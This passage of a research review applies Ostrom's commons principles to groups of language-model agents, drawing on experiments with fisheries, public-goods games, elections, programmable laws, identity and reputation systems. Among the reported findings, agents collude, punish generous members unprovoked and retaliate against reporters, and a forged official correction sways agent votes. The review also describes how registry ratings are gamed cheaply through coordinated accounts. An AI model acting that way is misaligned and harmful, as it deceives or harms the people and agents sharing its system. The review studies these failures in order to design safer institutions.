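Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns. The models without special training in reasoning, including Llama and GPT-4o, cooperated more as the game went on. Groups of o1-mini, a reasoning model, gradually left the group with sanctions and stopped contributing. With low or medium reasoning, o3-mini contributed a fixed share of around half its tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning swung between cooperating and free-riding.

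People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. One possible reason is that the group loses nothing when a member spends a token on a reward, because the token goes to another member. A token spent on punishment leaves the group four tokens poorer. But an agent that rewards freely gives free-riders no reason to change.

The experiment also doesn't show that sanctions caused the cooperation. GPT-4o groups almost never punished anyone, and o3-mini at medium reasoning always chose the group with sanctions yet contributed little more than half. Most models had only five runs, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning had one each. The contrast between reasoning models and others may not last, since newer reasoning models did better than similar models at conserving the fish in GovSim.

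### When the option to punish makes things worse

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested the effect of punishment directly by having small open-weight models play the same game with and without it. In a very similar game played by students in 16 cities, the option to punish usually raised contributions. Among the nine models that allowed a comparison, it lowered final-round contributions for four, in one case by more than half of the available tokens.

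The models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls, while two that never punished didn't change. Several models had little room to improve because they already contributed nearly everything without punishment. Small models can also be erratic. In a different game, one cooperated 58 percentage points less when Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in its instructions.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar failure. In the human study it used for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. The same option slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some agents punished the most generous member in the first round, before anyone had provoked them. Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment among people, but being punished had almost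 no effect on whether the agents punished others in the next round.

Even a penalty imposed on the right agent may not change its behavior. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town in which agents running on Grok models could steal, fight and set fire to buildings. In one of their studies, a single agent committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, it typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them. When reports came with firm proof from a shared record, the other agents seemed to commit fewer crimes, but the record made no difference unless someone acted on it.

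The main offender's prompt had steered it toward crime, so the town is a hard test for deterrence. The three researchers also helped design the software they were testing, which prevented all crimes when they set it to block them in advance. Still, the result differs sharply from the market experiment, where warnings and fines reduced collusion between firms. Those firms had instructions to make a profit, each fine reduced it, and they received a notice of their standing every round. A penalty probably works only if it affects something the agent is already pursuing and the agent connects it with what it did. It is also unclear whether a penalty can matter at all to an agent that its operator can copy or restart.

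### Putting the fish back

A group can also protect a resource without changing the offender's behavior. *Restitution Over Deterrence* reports an experiment in which language-model agents shared a fishery with one greedy outsider. Without formal penalties, the fish were gone within two or three rounds, and social pressure didn't prevent this. The researchers then let the agents decide by majority vote to return an agent's catch to the water immediately. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

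The doubling lake shows why timing could matter so much. Suppose four agents take 10 fish each from a full lake of 100 and an outsider takes 50, leaving only 10. The table shows what happens under each response.

| Response | Fish at the start of the next round |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Expel the outsider, who keeps the catch | 20 |
| Return the 50 fish after the others have bred | 70 |
| Return the 50 fish at once | 100 |

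Expelling the outsider prevents another theft but leaves the lake nearly empty, and the four remaining agents would have to stop fishing for three rounds to refill it. If the stolen fish are returned at once, they can breed with the rest, so the lake recovers even if the outsider tries to steal again every round.

Making an agent return its catch therefore works more by preventing overuse than by deterring it. It also requires a resource that can be returned. An agent can give up a dentist's appointment while there is still time for someone else to use it, but it can't return computing time it has already used or the hour a volunteer spent reading a worthless paper. For these resources, the software would have to block excess use before it happened, or the group would have to take an equal amount from the agent's future allowance. The second option delays restitution, and restitution was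 less effective in the experiment when it was delayed.

The results come from eight runs, each with a different random seed. That is enough to detect an improvement this large, but the exact size is uncertain and any finer ranking of the penalties is doubtful. A greedy outsider is also an easy target for a vote. Since some agents punish generous members, they could use the same power to take a careful member's catch.

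Social pressure had some effect. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. In GovSim, groups of GPT-4o agents had also sometimes persuaded a selfish newcomer to catch less. But unlike returning the catch, persuasion depends on how the newcomer responds.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* compares more ways of enforcing cooperation. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the fourth, two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other.

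The researchers added one of four arrangements to each game. The first was repetition, in which the same players met again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. The second was reputation, in which players met new partners but could see their recent record. The third was a mediator, a published plan that chose actions for any player that delegated its decision to it. The fourth was a contract, which moved points between players depending on what they did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

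The table shows average earnings on a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 100 (everyone cooperates). For the last column, the researchers simulated users who switch to whichever models earn most. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

| | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32 | |
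| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 23 | |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, players could sustain full cooperation under all of these arrangements, except perhaps the simpler form of reputation, where the guarantee is weaker. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player earns 0. Suppose a player cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. With an 80 per cent chance of each further round, the partner earns 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average by always cooperating. If it defects from the start, it earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7.

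That threat works only if the partner carries it out and the player expects it to. A contract removes the doubt. Suppose a lone defector must give the cooperator *t* points. Cooperating is then better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − *t*, and against a defector if *t* > 1. Any transfer above 1 point therefore makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. The transfer compensates the cooperator, much as returning fish replenishes the lake.

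Reputation did badly even though monitoring was free and accurate. The agents mostly defected against partners that had just defected, as the theory requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought little reward. Showing them more history made the results worse. In principle, a player can use the longer record to distinguish a partner that defected to punish a cheat from one that simply cheated, but the models seem to have had trouble doing so.

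Ostrom's farmers needed to know what their neighbours were doing, but that knowledge was not enough for these agents. They did best when the arrangement itself imposed consequences for violations. Under that arrangement, imitating the highest earners also helped bring cooperation close to its maximum, whereas in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, users who did so drove cooperative strategies out of large groups.

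These games involve only two or three players and no stock that can run out. The researchers repeated each pairing of models just three times, so single results are less reliable than the averages. They also assumed that contracts enforce themselves, but between agents of different companies, somebody would have to verify what each agent did and collect the payment.

### Does it help to start small?

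None of these experiments isolates Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions. The vote in the fishery takes away the whole catch at once, and the punishment games let each player choose a penalty of any size. To test graduated sanctions, researchers would need to compare a penalty that rises with each offence with a flat one, while keeping detection and the average penalty the same.

The market experiment comes closest to testing graduated sanctions on language-model agents. Its penalties rose step by step from a warning to suspension. The system refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence of collusion had not lasted long enough. Firms that competed again could earn credits that lowered their fines, and they earned 30 credits over 90 runs. Before the main runs, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the fines and credits to choose their settings. But their main comparison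 was between the whole system and no enforcement, so it can't show whether a flat fine would have worked as well. Pitt's simulation compared rising penalties with expulsion for a first offence, but the programmers had decided how its agents would respond.

*MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) models a shared pasture to test whether agents would develop graduated sanctions unprompted. In preliminary runs, the groups repeatedly collapsed in one of four ways, such as when one agent's overgrazing led the others to overgraze too. The agents could add or remove their own cows and send messages, but they could not fine anyone, so they could have sanctioned one another only by sending messages or adding cows.

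Starting with light sanctions may matter for different reasons among agents than among people. Ostrom thought a heavy first fine might turn a reliable neighbour against the system. Agents that don't react to punishment can't be alienated like this, though the offenders in the simulated town did turn on those who reported them. A stronger reason to start lightly is that monitors can make mistakes. If a monitor misreads a log, a warning does an innocent agent little harm and gives its operator time to object. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, uses graduated sanctions partly for this purpose. An offender first gets a warning, then a limit on how fast it can act, then a loss of privileges and finally a ban. The early steps alert the operator. If the agent keeps no memory and the operator doesn't respond, the speed limit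 still reduces the damage.

### What a penalty needs besides force

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by X. Angelo Huang, Van QT Truong and colleagues, distinguishes a sanction from the arrangements that make it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Huang and colleagues don't want more punishment as such, and they warn that one punishment can set off others and that groups may fail to repair the damage afterwards.

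The distinction helps explain why similar penalties had such different effects. In the punishment games, there was no agreed rule behind a loss of three tokens, so an agent had to guess the reason for it. The notices in the market experiment reduced this guesswork. In the fishery vote, most of the group had to back a penalty, but taking an agent's entire catch would be disproportionate if it had exceeded its limit by one fish. A mistaken fine is easy to refund in principle, but the market's published list of standings includes no step for a firm to contest a fine.

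Ostrom's communities attended to more than the penalty. The Japanese villagers who cut poles too early donated to the school and remained members in good standing. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues treat her principle on sanctions as one of restorative justice, in which an offender makes amends and rejoins the group. An experiment with agents could vary the circumstances of a sanction one at a time, for example by imposing the same fine with and without an explanation, or under a rule the agents had chosen and one they had not.

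## Can AI agents make and change their own rules?

The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied mostly made their own rules. In the experiments described so far, researchers usually wrote the rules for the agents, or let them vote on a single measure such as returning a stolen catch. Three recent studies let agents do more of what Ostrom called collective choice. In one, agents voted on a fishing policy written in ordinary words. In another, they elected a leader, and in the third, they wrote laws as computer programs that took effect automatically.

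### A policy in plain words

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), had groups of ten agents share a lake. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1, and caught fish in proportion to its effort and to the number in the lake. It ate a fixed amount every round and died if its balance fell below zero. Nobody told the agents how fast the fish bred or how large a catch the lake could sustain, so they had to work this out from their own results and from the other agents' effort and earnings.

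After fishing, an agent could fine another agent. Each agent then proposed a community policy, and the group voted on the proposals. All the agents saw the text of the winning policy in the next round, but only the threat of fines enforced it.

Some groups corrected a bad start. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 began with a policy of full effort from everyone, believing this would keep the lake full. By round 10 they had lowered the effort to 0.6. By round 40 they had voted that villagers should pay part of their earnings into a common pool to keep everyone alive, although the simulation gave them no way to share fish.

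To find out what made groups last, the researchers removed the voting, the chance to learn from successful villagers, or both. They tested three models this way, in runs of up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any villager starved.

| | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither voting nor learning from others | 16.2 |
| Learning from others only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
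| Both | about 23 |

The last figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0. Voting alone did best in groups whose members started with selfish beliefs, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". These groups lasted 38 rounds on average.

Learning from others added little because the villagers who look most successful may be the ones depleting the lake. If one villager fishes with an effort of 1 and another with 0.5, the first catches twice as much in every round until the stock collapses, but both bear the loss of fish. Villagers who copy the top earner therefore fish harder, and the lake empties sooner. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users who copied high earners drove out restraint in much the same way. Imitation did help in some groups that started with cautious beliefs, presumably because the villagers they copied weren't overfishing.

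The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B groups lasted about 32 rounds on average. GPT-4o groups lasted fewer than 17, barely longer than the average group with neither voting nor imitation. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

### An elected leader

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In most runs, four of the eight agents were candidates and the other four voted. Each candidate had an assigned character that the voters could not see. An altruistic candidate would give up its own catch to help others, a prosocial one aimed for everyone to do well, an individualistic one aimed only to do well itself, and a competitive one aimed to beat the rest.

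At the start of each of six cycles, the candidates wrote agendas, and the candidate with the most votes became leader. After the agents fished, only the leader saw each agent's actual catch. The leader then reported on the catches to the group and opened the discussion. Each agent decided its own catch, so the winning agenda was not binding. The fish stock was less predictable than in the original game because the fish remaining after each cycle multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3.

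The researchers ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 per cent longer. Compared with groups under a fixed leader, the reported gains were 16.7 per cent in catch and 35.5 per cent in survival time. But the paper's detailed results don't support the figures for the comparison with leaderless groups. Averaged over all the settings, those gains are about 43 per cent in catch and 58 per cent in survival time.

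The table shows how many of the six cycles groups survived when the agents had instructions to be honest.

| | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader | Fixed competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

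Groups of Gemini agents hardly needed a leader to survive, though they caught far more fish with one. When the instructions allowed agents to mislead each other, elections did not help groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents survive longer.

A fixed prosocial leader outlasted the average elected leader in every setting. Elected leaders still did better than fixed leaders overall, mainly because the fixed leaders included competitive ones, who usually ruined the lake in the first cycle. Without them, elected leaders keep only a slight lead. Voters were good at avoiding competitive candidates, who often received no votes. An election is therefore useful when nobody knows in advance which candidate to trust, but an operator who does know could do as well or better by appointing that candidate.

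It is harder to tell how much voting helped compared with having no leader. Half the agents in an eight-agent election were candidates with assigned characters, and some of them took very little. In the GPT-4.1 groups of 20 with one candidate of each type, the altruist took an average of 0.3 tons of fish a cycle, while the competitive candidate took 6.6. The leaderless groups had no altruists, so some of the fish in the groups that voted may have survived because of who was in them. Choosing a leader by lot from the same candidates could have separated the two effects.

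### Laws that run as programs

Gregory Rehm made the votes binding in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026). In GovSim-SelfGovern, his version of GovSim, five agents fish the doubling lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and if they run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

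After fishing and talking, each agent may propose one law, written as a short program. A law can limit catches, move fish between the agents' accounts and a shared treasury, or remove an agent from the group. By default, the software takes back anything an agent catches above its limit.

The software first runs each proposal on a copy of the game. If the proposal breaks a basic rule, for example by creating fish from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it. If the proposal passes this test, the voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

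Rehm ran the game at three levels of scarcity, with eight models and five runs of each. A run counted as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved.

| | Sustainable yield each round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough | 50 at first, falling to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little | 50 at first, falling to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

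When fish were plentiful, 12 matched pairs of runs had success only in the group with laws, and 3 had success only in the group without them. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, which made a chance finding more likely. After he corrected for this, the figure rose to 21 per cent, so the improvement is promising but uncertain. It also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded without laws but succeeded in four of five runs with them, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

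The laws hardly helped when resources were scarce. When there was just enough, the agents had to save the early surplus for later, and few groups managed it. In the harshest version, a full lake could eventually feed only four agents, so five could survive only with savings or resources from outside the lake.

Two changes raised the success rate in the harshest version from 1 run in 40 to 11 in 40. One was a treasury that started with 100 fish. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents are 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game lasts. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the fish. All five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs.

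The other change was extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. It had the same success rate as the first change, but the results for the agents were very different because all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved removing members. They count as successes because nobody starved, but the groups were smaller by the end.

### Proposing removal and voting it down

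Rehm also looked at what happened to the 2,171 valid laws that agents proposed without either change.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare, such as payments to poorer agents | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would happen only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents were willing to write laws that removed members, but they almost never passed them. In the harshest version, they voted on 118 laws that named agents to remove, and 91 of these would each have removed at least two. The agents facing removal voted yes 6 per cent of the time. Those who would have stayed voted yes only 18 per cent of the time, so self-interest does not fully explain why the laws failed.

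Agents often turned against laws they had written. Nearly all the removal laws selected agents by a general test, such as who had caught too little, rather than by name. An agent learned whom its law would remove only when the software tested it. In runs of the harshest version without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own law 66 per cent of the time if it would remove only others, and 19 per cent of the time if it would remove them.

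Only one of the 91 proposed laws passed. It was described as a "fair lottery", but its code ranked agents by how long they had been active. The law removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. The remaining agent reached round twelve, the only success in the 40 runs.

In this game, refusing to expel a member who had done nothing wrong usually led to a worse outcome than expelling one. On average, fewer than one of the five agents was still alive after twelve rounds. Even so, refusing isn't obviously a mistake, and many people would refuse too. Rehm also tried letting one agent pass laws without a vote. All 32 removal laws then took effect, but only 15 per cent of the runs succeeded. With so few runs, this might be no real improvement on majority voting.

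### The same law on a different ballot

The agents did pass some removal laws that would act only in a future crisis. To test why, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put versions of it to all eight models. The law removes any agent that cannot support itself when the stock falls below a set level. One version set the level above the current stock, so the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim. It won 8 per cent of the votes. Another set the level at 10 fish, below the current stock, so the law would remove nobody yet and the ballot listed no effects. It won 55 per cent.

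These two ballots differ in timing and naming, so Rehm ran a second test to separate the two effects. The table shows the percentage of votes in favour.

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9% | 15% |
| Removal in a later crisis | 33% | 55% |

Timing made the larger difference. This emergency rule would have come too late to save the group, because when only 10 fish are left, removing one agent leaves four others who need 28 fish. Agents can still have good reasons to accept an emergency rule and reject an immediate expulsion, since the emergency may never come.

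Late removals also seemed to help little in the live games. All seven runs in which agents first removed a member by round three succeeded, compared with one of the six in which the first removal came in round six or later. The sample is small, and the groups that acted early may already have been doing better. Still, the agents seem to have preferred to remove members late, when it was least likely to help.

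Two thirds of the voters on the deferred version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most of them had noticed what the law did. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, 80 per cent mentioned it. Support fell to 4 per cent for the immediate removal and 35 per cent for the deferred one, so the gap remained.

### Do the votes count as consent?

An operator might want to treat a vote as the agents' considered consent to a rule. Such consent requires at least that the agents understood how the rule would affect them and would not change their minds merely because someone pointed out those effects. Rehm's results suggest that many of these votes fall short of this standard.

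Every ballot included figures from which a careful voter could work out who was at risk. When the deferred law threatened the voter, 54 per cent voted yes if the ballot left out the name, but only 15 per cent did if the ballot stated it. Voters who weren't given the name knew that the law would remove somebody, but many had apparently not worked out that they were next. When the law threatened another agent, naming that agent lowered support only from 56 to 51 per cent.

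The votes also depended heavily on what the agents had just read. In a separate test of 5,760 ballots, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that removed one named member immediately. Under severe scarcity, they accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A short note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note about looking after themselves lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note also promised that the group's survival would reward sacrifice, which gave them a reason to accept removal. Whichever note they had read, the agents said they saw a moral cost on more than 90 per cent of ballots, so their stated concern was a poor guide to how they would vote.

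False information could be even more powerful. Rehm searched for a message that would change the vote of Qwen 3.5 Flash and settled on a forged official correction, which claimed that fish were fatally scarce and that the agent facing removal had agreed to go. With the forged correction, 37 of 40 ballots favoured removal, compared with 3 of 40 with an ordinary message.

Wording can sway human voters too, so a framing effect alone doesn't make a vote worthless. The agents also showed some consistent preferences. For example, a note requiring a documented offence and a prior warning before any removal lowered support for removing another agent by 28 points and had some effect in all eight models. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points.

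Whoever writes the agents' instructions and ballots can decide much of a vote's outcome. An operator can reasonably use votes to choose between rules and then check whether the resource does better. To treat a majority as the agents' agreement, the operator would need stronger evidence, such as the same result on ballots that are worded differently and also spell out the rule's later effects. Even then, stable votes would show only that the agents' preferences are consistent, not that the agents have interests a vote can protect.

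### Small groups and short games

The three studies provide some evidence that agents can agree on useful rules, but they don't show that agents follow rules better when they have chosen them. Among people, better compliance is one of the main attractions of collective choice. In the law-making game, the software enforced every law, so the agents had little chance to disobey. In the elections, agents could ignore the winner's agenda, but there was no comparison group that received the same agenda from an unelected source. Gupta and colleagues compared groups that voted on a policy with groups that had no shared policy, so the benefit may have come from having any common target rather than from voting on it.

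The agents also could not change how they made decisions. In Ostrom's terms, they could rewrite the operational rules, but the researchers had fixed the constitutional ones, including who could vote and how many votes a proposal needed. All the agents in each run used the same model, so a majority of five may reflect one model's tendencies more than five separate judgements.

Most groups had between five and ten members, and the games were capped at 6, 12 or 50 rounds. No new members arrived, and no group had to live with a rule after the reasons for it had gone. These experiments can show whether a group of agents gets through its first crisis, but not whether its institutions would last.

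A longer experiment, *Emergence World* (2026), placed groups of ten agents in a simulated town for up to 15 days of real time. The agents had a constitution and could pass laws, but nothing enforced them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the death of every agent. In the world where every agent ran on Grok, all ten were dead within four days. All ten also died in the GPT-5-mini world, though with little violence, and three survived in a world that mixed models.

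Each world ran only once, so these outcomes don't support a ranking of the models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, ran it many times with Grok agents, and found large differences between runs with identical rules. A single run therefore can't show whether a society failed because of its model, its laws or bad luck.

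## Where does the comparison with human communities fail?

Ostrom's principles assume several characteristics that the people she studied already had. They kept one identity for life, so Törbel needed no rule to ensure that a villager fined one summer would be the same person the next. They also expected to need the resource later, disliked paying fines, judged for themselves what they saw, and knew the place from long use. AI agents may lack any of these characteristics, and some are easier to supply than others.

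### What a new name costs

An operator can delete an agent and start an identical one under a new name within seconds. This limits what any penalty can do. Let *B* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of detection and *S* the penalty. If a new identity costs *c*, an agent that faces a penalty above *c* can abandon its name and pay *c* instead. It never loses more than the smaller amount, so the penalty deters only if

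*p* × min(*S*, *c*) > *B*.

With a gain of 10 and a detection rate of one in four, both the penalty and the cost of a new identity must be above 40.

| Penalty | Cost of a new identity | Expected loss | Deters a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 | no |
| 50 | 100 | 12.5 | yes |
| 50 | 5 | 1.25 | no |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.25 | no |

If an agent can escape a penalty by buying a new name for 5, raising the penalty from 50 to 1,000 doesn't increase deterrence. Better monitoring doesn't solve the problem either, because even certain detection would deter only violations that gain the agent less than 5.

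Graduated sanctions are especially vulnerable to name changes because a new name also erases the record of past offences. Suppose the fines are 5, 20 and 80, and a new identity costs 10. An agent pays the first fine, but when a monitor catches it again, the agent takes a new name to avoid paying 20, and its next fine is 5 again. It loses an average of 7.5 per detected offence and never reaches the fine of 80.

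The cost *c* includes any fee, plus whatever the agent loses by giving up its old name, such as a deposit or a good reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation a reputation system can sustain when names are free. In their model, players are randomly paired each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each can see the record attached to the other's current name. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

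If names are permanent, players only need to punish whoever misbehaved in the previous round. If names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so established players have to treat all newcomers badly at first to make a new name unattractive. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship immediately to an established buyer. Honest newcomers pay for this because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, the best average payoff that cooperation can reliably sustain is

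1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 for full cooperation. That is 0.995 if 1 per cent of players leave each round and 0.89 if 20 per cent do. The loss is small when players stay for a long time. But the proof covers only turnover below 30 per cent, and an agent that runs for a single job has no later rounds in which to benefit from a good name.

Charging an entry fee for each name would remove the need to mistreat newcomers, but the fee affects rich and poor differently. In one example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and some are so wealthy that they value money only a hundredth as much as the others do. Cheating once gains 1 unit, so the fee must be about 100 to deter a wealthy player. The other players can earn only about 10 during their stay, so they would not join. Similarly, a fee large enough to restrain a big company's agents could exclude a hobbyist's.

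Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one name per community. An intermediary would check who was asking, but encryption would prevent it from learning which name it had certified. People could then keep their privacy without being able to escape a bad record by changing names. With AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue names to operators, because an operator can always create another agent to request a new name.

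### One operator with many votes

A participant who uses several names does more damage if the group votes, divides a resource equally among its members or relies on several members to confirm a report. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that it is hard to stop one participant from posing as many unless some authority vouches for participants' identities.

If a group requires every newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, a participant with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as a hundred members. If the group tests newcomers at different times, the same computer can take every test, and the number of false names has no limit. Vouching also fails, because if three vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, anyone who already holds three names can admit as many more as they like. These results matter for AI agents because a large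 company has far more computing power than a hobbyist.

ERC-8004, an open registry for AI agents, already has this problem. It runs on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and lets almost anyone register or rate an agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its records on three blockchains up to May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
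|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but the registry checks only the account, and an owner can easily open another. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source. Strangers who use the same currency exchange can also share a source, so the method may have flagged some independent reviewers. Even if it did, changing a score still costs little. The researchers recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation rather than each account.

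### Agents without a future

Families in Törbel expected their children to use the same pasture, whereas many agents exist for only one task. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, the threat to stop cooperating after a defection deters defection only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. An agent that expects to stop running after its current job has no such reason to cooperate. But its operator will probably return with another agent, so a record attached to the operator could make others' future cooperation depend on how the current agent behaves.

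Even a valuable record doesn't guarantee honesty, because people trust a reputable agent with more money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled this problem. Suppose an agent handles an amount *v* of its customers' money. It can earn a share *f* of that amount by working honestly or take a larger share θ by cheating. After cheating, it must pay *k* to start again. Leaving aside the cost of providing good service, cheating earns more in that round by

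(θ − *f*)*v* − *k*.

Suppose an agent earns a 5 per cent fee for honest work, can steal 60 per cent of the money it handles, and must pay $100 to start again after cheating. If it handles $100, it would end up with $45 less by cheating than it would by being honest, but if it handles $1,000, it would end up with $450 more. If it also had to forfeit a deposit of half the amount it handled, that $450 gain would become a $50 loss.

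The calculation leaves out the future income that an agent loses by cheating, which also grows with its reputation. A patient agent may therefore stay honest without a deposit. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also have a cost, because an honest agent can't use the money for anything else.

### Who feels the penalty?

The experiments with sanctions suggest that a fine changes an agent's behaviour only if it affects something the agent is already pursuing. The agent's operator, by contrast, loses real money or access to a service, and can replace or retrain the agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that AI agents are not legal entities and propose linking each agent to a person or company that is one, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The name need not be public. A website might learn only that a real person is responsible,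 while a court could find out who. Several parties could also share responsibility, such as an employee who uses an agent and their employer.

An operator may run thousands of agents, so investigators also need to know which one acted. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one conversation or run of an AI system. Investigators could use it to look up the instance's safety certificates and past incidents, as they can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance history. If one instance creates others, their identifiers could link back to it, so starting a helper agent would no longer hide who was responsible.

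Someone could attach a trusted agent's identifier to a different agent, or an operator could keep a trusted name and change the system behind it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) separates an agent's declared identity from its memory, which can change, and from the procedures it follows. If the operator installs a new model under the old name, the old record becomes weak evidence of how the agent will behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends checking credentials again after such a change. It also recommends that credentials expire and that agents be unable to transfer them.

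Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, also wants identifiable operators to answer for their agents. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents, which holds operators accountable and records which model produced each contribution. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers, so replacing an agent doesn't clear its operator's debts.

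This approach also needs faster safeguards, because an agent can repeat a harmful act hundreds of times before its operator reads the first complaint. It also fails if nobody can find the operator or the operator is a company with no assets. The earlier formula then applies to operators too, with *c* as the cost of setting up another company. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work on a large scale.

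### Ten copies, fewer than two opinions

Villagers who vote or watch each other bring partly independent judgement, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If *N* agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent information as

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

separate agents.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Groups of 40 were no more accurate than groups of 5 or a single agent. When the study compared four model families, the correlation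 between families was 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

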